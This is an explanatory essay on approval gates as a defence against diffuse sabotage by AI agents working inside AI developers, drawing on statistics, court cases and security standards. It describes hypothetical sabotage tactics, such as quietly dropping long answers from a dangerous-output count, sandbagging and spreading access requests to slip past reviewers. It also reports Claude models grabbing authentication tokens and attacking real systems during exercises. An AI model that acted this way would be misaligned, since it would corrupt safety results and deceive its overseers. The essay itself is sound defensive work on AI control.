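# Approval gates against diffuse AI sabotage: what they catch and what they cost

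## What is diffuse sabotage, and what is a gate?

AI companies now hand much of their own work to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can run commands and edit files as well as write text. These agents repair the company's software, run its experiments and help train its next models. An approval gate is a point where some of that work must stop until a reviewer approves it. Software teams have long used gates to catch mistakes. Gates might also defend against sabotage, in which an AI system damages the work, systems or decisions of the organisation using it, in pursuit of a goal its operators do not share.

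Sabotage can be spread across many small acts or concentrated in one. An agent might help with several hundred safety experiments over a year and make each of them slightly worse. It might leave a bug in one, spend a week on an unpromising idea in another, and trace a crash to the wrong cause in a third. A competent assistant also does all of these things by accident. Another agent might copy the company's model weights (the large files of numbers that make up a trained model) to a server outside the company. It would need to do this only once, and hardly any honest task would explain it.

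Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes both cases in its *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out eight pathways by which sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe. Spoiling the experiments would require frequent, simple misbehaviour, with the model "unsystematically taking easy opportunities to act inept when they arise". Copying the weights would require rarer but more complex misbehaviour, and Anthropic expects the attempt to begin with a fairly small number of highly suspicious actions.

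Diffuse sabotage does serious harm only through many acts, each of which is weak evidence of bad intent. Concentrated sabotage needs just one or a few acts to do serious harm, but each would be strong evidence of bad intent if seen. Both terms, and the idea that they mark the ends of a spectrum, come from *How can we solve diffuse threats* (2025) by the AI safety group Redwood Research.

The second measure is the ratio of how often a sabotaging agent would commit the act to how often an honest agent would. Multiplying the earlier odds of sabotage by this ratio gives the odds after the act is discovered. As an invented example, suppose the odds that an agent is a saboteur start at one to a thousand. If honest agents leave a certain kind of bug in 5 out of 100 tasks, and saboteurs leave it in 10, the ratio is 2. Finding one such bug raises the odds only to two to a thousand, which is too low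 to justify withdrawing the agent. If honest agents send weights to an outside server once in a million sessions, and saboteurs do so once in a hundred, the ratio is 10,000. A single sighting raises the odds to ten to one in favour of sabotage.

Many cases fall in between. An agent that taints a later model's training data has to insert a fair number of bad examples, each subtle enough not to expose the agent. Anthropic rates this pathway moderate for both frequency and complexity. It uses "complexity" to mean the difficulty of the hardest single act, which is separate from how incriminating the act looks.

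The distinction matters because the usual defence is to catch the model in the act. Anthropic reasons that detecting just a handful of unambiguous attempts could lead it to pull a model from key deployments or monitor it far more heavily. That reasoning suits concentrated sabotage, but not an agent whose every act has an innocent explanation, and the company more or less concedes this. It rates monitoring as a weak safeguard against diffuse sandbagging (deliberately performing worse than one can) and relies mainly on its evidence that Claude Opus 4.6, the model under assessment, is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to sandbag this way.

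In February 2026 Anthropic also judged that selective sandbagging would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to implement a particular experiment or safeguard, because people still took part in every critical piece of research. A fourfold delay to safety work would still be a considerable harm, and Anthropic expected the protection from human involvement to weaken as agents took over more of the research.

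### From an instruction to running software

Most of an agent's work for a software team ends up as code. For example, suppose a researcher has a program that asks a new model thousands of questions and counts the dangerous answers. The program crashes whenever an answer is very long, so the researcher asks an agent, in ordinary English, to find out why and fix it.

The instruction starts a session, the stretch of work that the agent does on its own. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), agents can run independently for minutes or hours, using software tools and trying again until they reach a solution. Here the agent copies the program, then reads the copy, edits it and runs it to see whether the crash is gone. Nothing that colleagues use has changed yet.

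A session can still do harm directly, because the agent issues commands, short typed orders to the computer, that can delete a file or send data elsewhere as soon as they run. Coding tools therefore often pause to ask the user's permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually showed employees any command that was not on their list of allowed ones, though most employees had set it to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

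The agent can easily stop the crash, either by repairing the code that handles long answers or by making the program skip every answer above a certain length. Skipping long answers also leaves any dangerous material in them out of the count, so the new model looks safer than it is. This shortcut would suit a diffuse saboteur because hurried programmers often take similar ones.

When the agent finishes the work, it opens a pull request, a set of code changes for review before they join the shared code. The pull request shows which lines are removed and added, with a short description of the change's purpose. A reviewer reads it and can approve it, ask questions or send it back, while automatic tests check that the program still works.

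At Anthropic in February 2026, people had to review code before it entered the shared codebases. A Claude model also checked proposed changes for common errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effect. The mismatch check is relevant to the skipped answers because a change described as a crash fix would contain a line that discards data. Only the human reviewer could block a change.

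After approval, the change is merged, which means it becomes part of the shared version of the code. The system records who proposed it, who approved it and when, and other people and agents start to build on it. The last step is deployment, when a person or an automatic process installs the merged code on the machines that do the real work. If the code runs a website, customers notice the difference at this point. In the researcher's case, the people who decide whether to release the model start to receive the program's count of dangerous answers, which is now too low.

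Research code often never reaches the merge step. A researcher may run the program from the agent's copy, read off the number and move on without opening a pull request. Anthropic notes that research code enters its main codebase less consistently than infrastructure code. A check at the merge would miss any sabotage in code that is used this way.

### Four kinds of gate

A gate is a point that an effect must pass to become real, where a reviewer, either a person or a program, can refuse it and the system keeps a record. Much of what developers call monitoring does not meet this definition. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic ran an automatic supervisor over at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that its coding agent produced for more than 90% of employees. The supervisor read them after the fact, so it could raise an alarm about an effect but not prevent it.

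Where a gate exists, the decisive action is the single recorded act, such as a merge or a grant of access, without which the harm cannot take effect. Four kinds of gate cover most of an agent's consequential actions.

Merge approval, the decision to let a pull request into the shared code, is the most familiar gate. Software teams used it long before they began using AI agents.

A permission grant is a decision to let an agent take one action, or a whole class of actions from then on. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguish a system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities its environment gives it to affect the world, from its permissions, which are its authorisations to use them. For example, an agent on a networked computer has the affordance of sending files out, but it may not have permission to do so. They advise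 granting the minimum that the task requires.

Experiment sign-off means approving an experiment before it runs, or before anyone relies on its result. It could catch the researcher's faulty count even if the code behind it was never submitted for merging.

Privileged actions are those that ordinary accounts cannot take, such as reading model weights or changing a monitoring system. A typical gate for these actions is approval by a second person. At Anthropic, for example, another employee has to approve a request for access to the weights.

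Only some sabotage has to pass through a gate. A funnelled threat is sabotage that cannot cause harm without passing a gate where a reviewer can recognise it. Both conditions matter, because the skipped answers might go through a merge review in full view and still be approved if the reviewer mistook the line for a reasonable shortcut.

### How much of the work agents now do

Gates matter more when agents do more of the work, and at the leading developers agents do a great deal of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in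 productivity. But quantity still matters for a gate, because a reviewer has to read the useless lines as well as the useful ones.

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic gives no percentage but says Claude writes a large majority of the code merged into its production codebases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company says this has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

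Agents at Anthropic began working more hours than people in March 2026, according to a company study described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. By August, the agents that individual employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, such as an instruction, a decision or an approval. Human attention was therefore already scarce before anyone proposed using more of it to guard against sabotage.

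Google's figures support the same conclusion. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since called such percentages uninformative because AI now influences nearly every line that Google ships. In Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, he instead cites the four weeks after Google launched its internal coding agent, Argon, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and rollbacks (reversals of submitted changes) fell by about a third.

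Mint rightly adds that these numbers do not isolate the effect of AI. Still, they suggest that the extra code was no worse in ways that engineers noticed within a month. Faults that resemble ordinary mistakes and do their damage slowly are probably the last to show up in a count of rollbacks.

The share seems to be lower outside the AI developers. In a survey by the software company Sonar, also covered by EconoTimes, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. The comparison is loose because Sonar's figure is older, self-estimated and includes code that AI only helped with. The developers intend to go further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company aims to build an automated AI researcher safely.

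By June 2026, Claude was reviewing Anthropic's code as well as writing it, with an automated reviewer reading proposed changes before they could merge. The August report, which covers events up to 15 July, describes automated review running on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report, thezvi (2026) infers from this that people no longer do most of the company's code review. Anthropic does not say this itself, but it does expect human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

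Whether gates are worth building against diffuse sabotage depends on which diffuse threats they reach and how much of reviewers' time they take. An organisation can require the count of dangerous answers to go through a merge and a sign-off before anybody acts on it, but it can hardly do the same for every piece of poor advice that an agent gives a researcher in conversation. The reviewer load is the number of items sent to reviewers multiplied by the time each needs. If agents send eight times as many items and each takes as long to read as before, a team needs eight times the reviewing hours or has to let some items through unread.

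## Why would forcing sabotage through a gate make it easier to detect?

Diffuse sabotage is hard to detect because honest agents make mistakes too, and an organisation that sees only mistakes can do little more than count them. A gate can help if it forces the saboteur to do something that honest agents rarely do. This section's running example uses invented numbers to show how much this could help.

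### Counting mistakes

Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 changes to its software each month, and 5% of them contain a serious but honest error, so it should expect 500 errors a month. If the errors are independent, the total will vary by chance, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 22. If sabotage then adds 200 errors that look just like the others, the total rises to about 700, which is nine standard deviations above the expected number and would almost never happen by chance.

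This calculation assumes that the organisation knows the rate of honest errors exactly. If the rate could be two percentage points higher or lower, honest errors alone could number from about 300 to 700, and the month with sabotage would look like an honest month at the top of that range.

Collecting more data does not solve the problem. Over a year, the sabotage adds 2,400 errors, about 32 standard deviations, but two percentage points of uncertainty also amount to 2,400 errors. Radio engineers face the same difficulty when detecting a faint transmission against background noise. Tandra and Sahai (2008) showed in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* that slight uncertainty about the noise sets a signal strength, the "wall", below which a detector fails however long it runs. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) derives a similar limit for several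 receivers that combine their readings.

The rate of honest mistakes is uncertain partly because it depends on who does which work. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes how this misled a Dutch court. Lucia de Berk, a children's nurse, went to prison for murder after a witness put the probability of so many deaths on her shifts at 1 in 342 million. Statisticians later objected to the model, the data collection and how the witness had combined figures from three hospitals, and the true probability may have been as high as 1 in 25. De Berk seems to have been a better nurse than many of her colleagues, and she had qualified for harder tasks. Her promotion coincided with a decision to move babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward. A court acquitted her in 2010.

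An organisation that gives its most capable agent the hardest code could make the same mistake. It may also lack a stable rate for comparison, because AI developers often replace their models and keep giving them harder work.

Counting works when the expected rate is well known. *Debate*, an article about monitoring surgeons, describes a chart that starts from each patient's expected probability of death. The score rises when a patient dies and falls when one survives, but it never drops below zero, so a long run of successes cannot mask a later decline. Imperial College has applied charts of this type to English hospitals since 2007, covering 122 diagnoses and procedures. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency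 care.

Hospitals can use data on many similar patients treated elsewhere to estimate how many deaths to expect, but a company in which one model does most of the work has no such comparison group. The Stafford alerts also pointed to bad care without indicating whether anyone intended it.

### How much one act reveals about intent

Even an excess of bad outcomes far beyond chance may not prove intent. In 1988 an American court tried the nurse Jane Bolding, whose patients were 47.5 times more likely to suffer cardiac arrest than those of other nurses. As Green and colleagues recount, an epidemiologist testified that the odds of this happening by chance were about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the statistics showed that she was present but didn't connect her to any criminal act.

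Statisticians measure the connection with the ratio used earlier to compare a bug with a copy of the model weights. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) calls it the likelihood ratio. The odds it multiplies are called the prior odds.

In the monthly example, 5% of changes contain a serious error if all the work is honest, and 7% do if there is sabotage. Finding one error therefore has a likelihood ratio of 7/5, or 1.4, so it raises the odds of sabotage only slightly.

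Weak evidence can accumulate, because the ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply. If the honest error rate is 5%, a month with 700 errors and 9,300 clean changes has a combined ratio of about 20 quadrillion. But if the honest rate is 7%, every ratio is 1, and so is their product. An organisation that does not know the honest rate therefore cannot tell whether the month provides overwhelming evidence of sabotage or none at all.

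Research has the same problem. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that auditors had great difficulty telling deliberate sabotage from the flaws of honest work (*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*).

Suppose an agent asks for permission to switch off the log of its own actions, although its task doesn't require it. If honest agents do this in one project out of 1,000, and a saboteur whose plan depends on it does so every time, the likelihood ratio is 1,000. If the odds of sabotage were 1 to 1,000 before the request, they are even after it. Reaching even odds by counting errors would take about 1,800 changes with 130 errors among them, and the organisation would still need to know the honest error rate exactly.

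The single request is also much less sensitive to a wrong estimate of how often honest agents make it. If they make such requests twice as often as the organisation believes, the ratio falls from 1,000 to 500 and the odds end at one to two instead of even, which is still ample reason to investigate.

The case of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered at least 15 of his patients, followed this pattern. Other doctors had noticed the high death rate among his patients, but a police inquiry in 1998 found too little evidence to charge him. Police then learned that someone had altered the wills of some former patients in his favour, and further investigation showed that he had falsified medical records to make dead patients look sicker than they had been. Every doctor has patients who die, but an honest doctor has no reason to falsify their records in this way.

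AI agents complicate this because they sometimes overreach without any hidden aim. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's February 2026 report on the "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" (digital keys that give access to a system) during internal use of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed such behaviour to the model trying to finish its task by any means.

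A more serious example came from cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models attacked real systems. Anthropic judged the actions misaligned but found that the models were trying to solve the exercises throughout and never tried to hide what they did. When the company edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked.

If over-eager agents make unjustified requests in one in 20 projects, the likelihood ratio in the example falls from 1,000 to 20, and one request raises the odds of sabotage only to one in 50. Green and colleagues give a medical parallel. If a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it has a likelihood ratio of 90, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1 in 12 chance of being ill. Training agents not to overreach would therefore also make any remaining unjustified requests better evidence of sabotage.

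The prior odds can also change. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

A reviewer at the gate can refuse an unjustified request without first deciding whether it came from a saboteur or an over-eager agent.

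### Three requests for access

In the organisation with 10,000 changes a month, the harm might instead require three separate grants of access that no honest task would justify. Assuming reviewers catch each unjustified request 60% of the time (hurried reviewers may do worse) and the reviews are independent, the chance of missing all three requests is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about 94%, even though each reviewer is only moderately good.

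Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes a similar argument about reversible harms. It argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts and that many would occur where the company monitors, so the company would probably detect at least one. The report excludes diffuse sandbagging from this argument.

The 94% depends heavily on the assumption of independence. In the trial of Sally Clark, a mother accused of murdering her two baby sons, a paediatrician put the probability of one sudden infant death in such a family at 1 in 8,543. He multiplied this figure by itself to get about 1 in 73 million for two. But, as the Stanford entry explains, a family can carry genetic or environmental risks that make a second death more likely after a first. An appeal court overturned Clark's conviction.

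Reviews can share a weakness. Suppose the 40% of requests that get through are those with a certain kind of plausible excuse, which every reviewer accepts. An agent that uses this excuse once can use it three times, so the second and third reviews add nothing and the chance of catching at least one request stays at 60%.

A mixture of the two cases is more realistic. If 20% of sabotage plans fall into a blind spot that all the reviewers share, and the reviewers' other misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one of the three requests is about 79%. Requiring ten grants instead of three would raise this to almost 80%, but no number of grants could raise it above 80%.

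Language models probably share blind spots with the models whose work they review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

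Using a different type of reviewer may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster "decision models" as graders. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort.

None of these studies measured reviews of access requests, so they cannot show where between 60% and 94% a real organisation would fall. But they make 94% hard to believe for three reviews by the same model, or even by three similar models. An organisation could improve its chances by giving the reviewers different information. For example, one reviewer could read the agent's stated reason while another, who has not seen it, checks which files the task needs.

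### Two ways to concentrate a threat

A gate can make sabotage easier to detect by forcing the agent to attempt more of it to do the same harm. Having to pass through the gate does not by itself make an act more suspicious. Suppose the 200 deliberate errors all have to pass a merge review that stops 60% of serious errors, honest or not. The reviewers will stop 120 of the deliberate errors and let 80 through, which reduces the harm. To get 200 past the gate, the agent would have to attempt about 500, which would raise the overall error rate to about 10%, outside the range that the organisation considers honest.

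If the agent settles for 80, however, detection is no easier than before. The reviewers are almost certain to catch at least one deliberate error, but they also catch about 300 honest ones, and nothing distinguishes the two. Their 420 refusals in the month are at the top of the range they might make without sabotage, which runs from 180 to 420 because the honest error rate is uncertain. The gate also leaves the sabotage spread across 200 small changes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.4.

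A gate can make diffuse sabotage easier to detect if the harm has to be assembled in one object that a reviewer can examine. Suppose an agent wants a dangerous model to look safe and plants one error in each of ten experiments. A reviewer who sees only one experiment would find what looks like an ordinary mistake. But if the company releases models only on the basis of a report that combines all ten experiments, a reviewer who finds the errors can also see that they all make the model look safer. If honest errors were equally likely to make the model look safer or more dangerous, all ten would make it look safer only once in 1,024 cases, whereas this saboteur's errors would do so every time.

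That ratio of 1,024 is probably too high. Researchers who hope for a good result tend to look harder for errors that spoil it, so the honest errors that remain may also lean towards safety. If 80% of them do, ten out of ten would point that way about 11% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would drop to around 9. That is still much stronger evidence than any single error provides, but it is far from proof.

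Similarly, a software backdoor might depend on three changes that are each harmless alone. Reviewers at the merge gate see these changes one at a time. But all three must be in the same release before anyone can use the backdoor, so a reviewer who examines the whole release has a chance to see how they fit together.

A gate can instead make the harm depend on a conspicuous request, as in the example of the three grants. The reviewer can then find the evidence in the request itself and doesn't have to spot a pattern among many small mistakes. But an agent that already has broad standing permissions can do the damage without making a request, which is another reason to follow the advice of Stix and colleagues and grant only the access a task requires.

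An organisation can gate too many permissions. If everyday tasks need approval, honest agents will constantly send requests, and some will be badly explained. This lowers the likelihood ratio, so an unjustified request is weaker evidence of sabotage, and reviewers also have less time to notice one. Gates should cover permissions that sabotage requires but ordinary work hardly ever does.

Some harms, such as poor advice spread over hundreds of conversations, never have to come together in one place or involve an unusual request. The organisation can detect these only by counting how often they occur.

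### When the argument holds

Reviewers must be able to see the harm in what they review. In the three-grant example, they had a 60% chance of recognising each bad request. If the requests look reasonable and reviewers recognise only 10% of them, the chance of catching at least one falls from 94% to 27%, even if the three reviews are fully independent. Reviewers who see a request without the task behind it may recognise fewer than 10%.

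Somebody must also investigate refusals. If a refusal has no consequences, the agent can ask again. With a 40% chance of approval each time, it needs an average of two and a half attempts per grant, so it would get all three grants after about seven or eight requests, despite four or five refusals.

The investigators need to keep an open mind, because suspicion affects what people find. Green and colleagues imagine a hospital ward where deaths double for reasons unrelated to a newly hired nurse. Unbiased experts would label twice as many deaths suspicious after her arrival as before it. If knowing when the nurse was working shifted the experts' judgements by just five percentage points in each direction, they would label six times as many. Green and colleagues recommend withholding such facts from the people who classify the deaths. An organisation could likewise ask someone to judge a refused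 request without telling them which agent made it or that the agent is under suspicion.

Finally, the organisation must be able to pool its records. An agent may make its three requests in separate sessions, weeks apart, to reviewers who don't talk to each other. Each reviewer sees one careless request with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 20. If the three requests are independent, their combined ratio is 8,000, which would turn odds of one to a thousand into eight to one in favour of sabotage. If the same over-eager habit produced all three, the combined ratio could be much closer to 20. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the agent's reason for each request, what it did after a refusal, and how often other agents on similar tasks ask for the same access. The record must also be complete, since an agent that can get the access without asking will leave no request to pool.

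## What makes a gate hard to avoid and its record trustworthy?

A gate is useful only if harmful actions have to pass through it, and its record only if nobody can rewrite it later. Computer security has rules for both, the oldest of which date from the first shared computers.

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports a panel's findings on how to do this safely. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the computer, but the controls inside it could contain only accidents, not an attack, because the designers had assumed that legitimate users meant no harm. Software teams likewise set up merge review to catch honest mistakes.

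*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) calls the new threat the "malicious user" because the term covers both foreign agents and disgruntled employees and avoids futile arguments about motives.

### Guarding every route

The panel's main defence was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a list of what a user may do whenever that user's program tries to use data, a device or another program. Anderson gave it three requirements: nobody can tamper with it, it always runs, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely.

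A consequence of the second requirement is that programs that skip the check become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements as well. Suppose a software team lets a release script change the shared code without review because the script only updates version numbers. An agent that can edit this script can then put anything into the shared code, so the team has to protect the script as part of the gate.

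Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. The hardware lifted this restriction while most of the operating system was running, even when the operating system was working on a user's behalf. The operating system could not be trusted as the guard instead, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

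No gate with a reviewer in it can fully meet the third requirement, because nobody can exhaustively test the judgement of a person or a language model. But the software around the reviewer, which refuses any merge without a valid approval, can be short enough for engineers to check line by line. They can therefore be fairly sure that a harmful change will reach a reviewer, though not that the reviewer will recognise it.

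The panel also worried about "trap doors", hidden entry points that a system's own builders leave behind. It wanted fully cleared people to write the security functions in a secure environment. AI developers whose agents write most of their code face the same risk, because an agent may well write the gate's code, so changes to that code need the strictest review.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published three years after Anderson's report, lists eight design principles. The most fundamental, they say, is complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They are sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the user's authority may have changed in the meantime. A standing permission for an agent reuses an earlier check in this way, and so does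 an approval that still counts after the agent has edited the pull request.

They also advise basing decisions on a list of what is allowed rather than a list of what is forbidden. Both lists will contain mistakes, but leaving an action off the allowed list by mistake blocks honest work, so somebody soon complains. An action mistakenly left off the forbidden list gets through, and the mistake may go unnoticed for years.

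Stix and colleagues advise giving AI agents minimal access, which is another of the eight principles, least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder add that this helps investigators, because they have fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

Separation of privilege means requiring two keys. Banks use it for safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

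### The Clark–Wilson model

Military security was mostly about keeping secrets, but a business often has more to fear from someone changing its accounts. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper on this difference in April 1987. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

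The model comes largely from bookkeeping. It separates constrained data, such as account balances, which must stay valid, from unconstrained data, which is everything else, including whatever a user types in. Only a "transformation procedure" can change constrained data, and a "verification procedure" checks that the data is valid, for example by confirming that the books balance. Nine rules connect these parts. People certify that the system meets five of them, and the system enforces the other four.

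| Clark and Wilson's rule | Equivalent at a merge gate |
|---|---|
| Certified: verification procedures correctly check that constrained data is valid | Tests check that the shared code works |
| Certified: each transformation procedure turns valid data into valid data | Engineers verify the merge software |
| Enforced: only certified procedures can change constrained data | Nobody can edit the shared code directly |
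| Enforced: each user can run only listed procedures on listed data | The agent can open a pull request but cannot merge it |
| Certified: these lists separate people's duties | The author of a change cannot approve it |
| Enforced: the system confirms each user's identity | Every agent session has its own account |
| Certified: every procedure logs enough to reconstruct what it did, and nobody can erase entries | The log keeps the change, the reviews and the result |
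| Certified: a procedure that takes in unconstrained data makes it valid or rejects it | The gate accepts or refuses the agent's copy of the code |
| Enforced: only those who certify a procedure can change its lists, and they cannot run it | People who set the merge rules cannot merge code under them |

This closely matches how approval gates work. The agent's working copy is unconstrained data, the shared code is constrained data, and the merge is the decisive action that turns the first into the second.

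Clark and Wilson illustrate separation of duties with a purchase. One person authorises the order, another records that the goods have arrived, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment. Several of them would have to conspire to make the company pay for goods that never arrived.

The match is weakest where the model depends on knowing what valid data looks like. An accountant can check whether the books balance, but no comparable test can establish that a program is free of sabotage. The program that skips long answers would pass any test that only checks whether it runs. The rule about unconstrained data is even harder to satisfy, because it requires the procedure to handle every possible input correctly, which no reviewer can guarantee.

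Duties need to be separated for each item of work as well as for each job title. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, proposed a mechanism that closely resembles the controls in paper-based offices. Each payment voucher carries a list of its steps and who has completed them, and the system stops anyone from performing more than one step on the same voucher. This suits agents well, since the same agent may write code and later review it.

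### Current versions of the rules

The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) applies similar rules to software today. Its *Source* requirements, now in version 1.2, have four levels. The first requires a version control system. The second adds an unbroken history and a record of how each version was created, and the third requires the system to continuously enforce the organisation's own rules. At the fourth level, two trusted people must agree to every change to protected code. They must also review any edits the author makes during the review.

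SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. On a strict reading, code that an agent uploads needs two human reviewers, while code that a trusted employee uploads needs review by only one other person. An organisation could avoid the extra work by treating the employee who directed the agent as the uploader, but that employee may never have read the code.

Under SLSA, an organisation may also permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review. A trusted robot is an automated program whose identity and code no single person can influence. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates a project's software components, and programs that copy code between repositories. An AI agent that acts on one user's instructions fits this definition poorly, although the organisation decides which robots to trust.

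SLSA grew partly out of Binary Authorization for Borg, which Google described in a white paper in 2019. Borg starts programs across Google's data centres. Before Borg runs a program, Binary Authorization checks the request against a policy for that service. The policy can require that the code came from the shared repository, that someone other than its author reviewed it, and that a trusted system built the program from it. The build system signs a record linking the finished program to its source. If the program fails the check, Borg can either block it or start it and raise an alert, depending on the policy. When Google announced SLSA in 2021, it said the check was mandatory for all its production workloads.

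A check at this point catches code that has bypassed the merge gate. If the same policy covered research machines, the researcher who ran the agent's unreviewed copy would have had to get it reviewed first. That requirement would make ordinary experiments very slow. A narrower rule could let researchers run any code but allow a number into a release report only if reviewed code produced it.

NIST, the US standards agency, includes dual authorisation in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. This control requires two authorised people to approve any command or other action on a list the organisation draws up. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and warns organisations to consider the risk of delay when safety depends on an immediate response. Another control allows an override in emergencies, such as a threat to life, as long as the system records it. An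 agent might try to cause or fake an emergency, so someone should review each use of the override soon afterwards.

These controls are optional. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems* sets minimum controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact, and none of the three sets includes dual authorisation for commands. The catalogue also repeats Anderson's three requirements almost word for word, but CSF Tools' *AC-25* lists no baseline that includes them. Release 5.2.0, which NIST (2025) issued that August, concentrated on software updates and left the dual-authorisation rule for commands unchanged.

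NIST is also adapting the catalogue to AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists planned guidance for single agents and for groups of agents, but as of October 2026 the only draft overlay on the project's page was an outline for predictive AI.

### Records that show tampering

Saltzer and Schroeder compared a good record of intrusion to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get the papers, but only by visibly damaging the cabinet. They thought computers could rarely offer this protection, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase any stored record of it.

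A tamper-evident log makes changes to old entries hard to hide. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, a short code that changes if anyone alters that earlier entry. Anyone who rewrites an old entry must therefore recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change. Git, the most widely used system for storing versions of code, links its versions in this way. As SLSA notes, removing one version from the history changes the identifier of every version built on top of it.

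An attacker who controls the whole log can still recalculate all the fingerprints. The organisation can detect this by sending the latest fingerprint every few minutes to a machine that neither the agents nor the log's administrators control. Any later change to the entries that fingerprint covers will produce a mismatch with the stored copy. Only entries written since the last fingerprint was sent can be changed without detection.

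Fingerprints cannot reveal an entry that was never written, so the gate should write its entry before the action takes effect and cancel the action if the log does not confirm receipt. Fingerprints also cannot correct an entry that was false from the start, so the gate should copy the facts directly from the system instead of relying on the agent's account of what it changed, which may be wrong.

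Administrators need limits too. One control in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* bars the people who manage access from also managing the audit system. Another, in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records.

### An agent asks to change a setting

Suppose the program that counts dangerous answers now has a setting for the longest answer it will read, set to 20,000 characters. An agent proposes lowering it to 4,000, saying that long answers make the program run out of memory. The change affects only one number in a configuration file, but it would have the same effect as the earlier shortcut of skipping long answers.

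| Step | Who may do it | What the log stores |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The agent | Its model version and session, its task and who assigned it, the old and new files, and its stated reason |
| Approve | An engineer who maintains the program and someone responsible for the safety results, neither of whom assigned the task | What each approver saw and checked, their decisions and reasons, and the rules in force at the time |
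| Execute | A deployment program with the only account that can change the setting | Fingerprints of the approved and installed files, the time, and whether the change succeeded |
| Audit | A person who took no part in the other steps and can read the log but not edit it | What the auditor examined and concluded |

The choice of approvers follows NIST's guidance on system changes, under which both people should have the expertise to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved (myctrl.tools, *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*). Before installing a file, the deployment program checks that its fingerprint matches the approved one, so the agent cannot get approval for one file and install another. If the approvers refuse, the log keeps the request and their reasons.

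Six months later, an auditor notices that the new model's count of dangerous answers is suspiciously low. The auditor traces the setting now in use to the log entry that recorded its installation, then uses the fingerprint in that entry to find the approved file and the agent's request. The auditor recalculates the log's fingerprints and compares them with the copies held elsewhere, then checks that both approvers had the authority to approve and did so after the agent's last edit.

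Once the auditor has established the sequence, they can investigate the reason for the change. Memory records from the earlier runs would show whether the program had been crashing. The auditor can also rerun the count on the stored answers with the old limit. Suppose this finds 50 dangerous answers where the release report gave 36. The auditor now knows what the change concealed, who approved it and what the approver had seen, and can search for other requests in which the same model gave a similar reason. This doesn't prove that the agent intended to hide the 14 missing answers.

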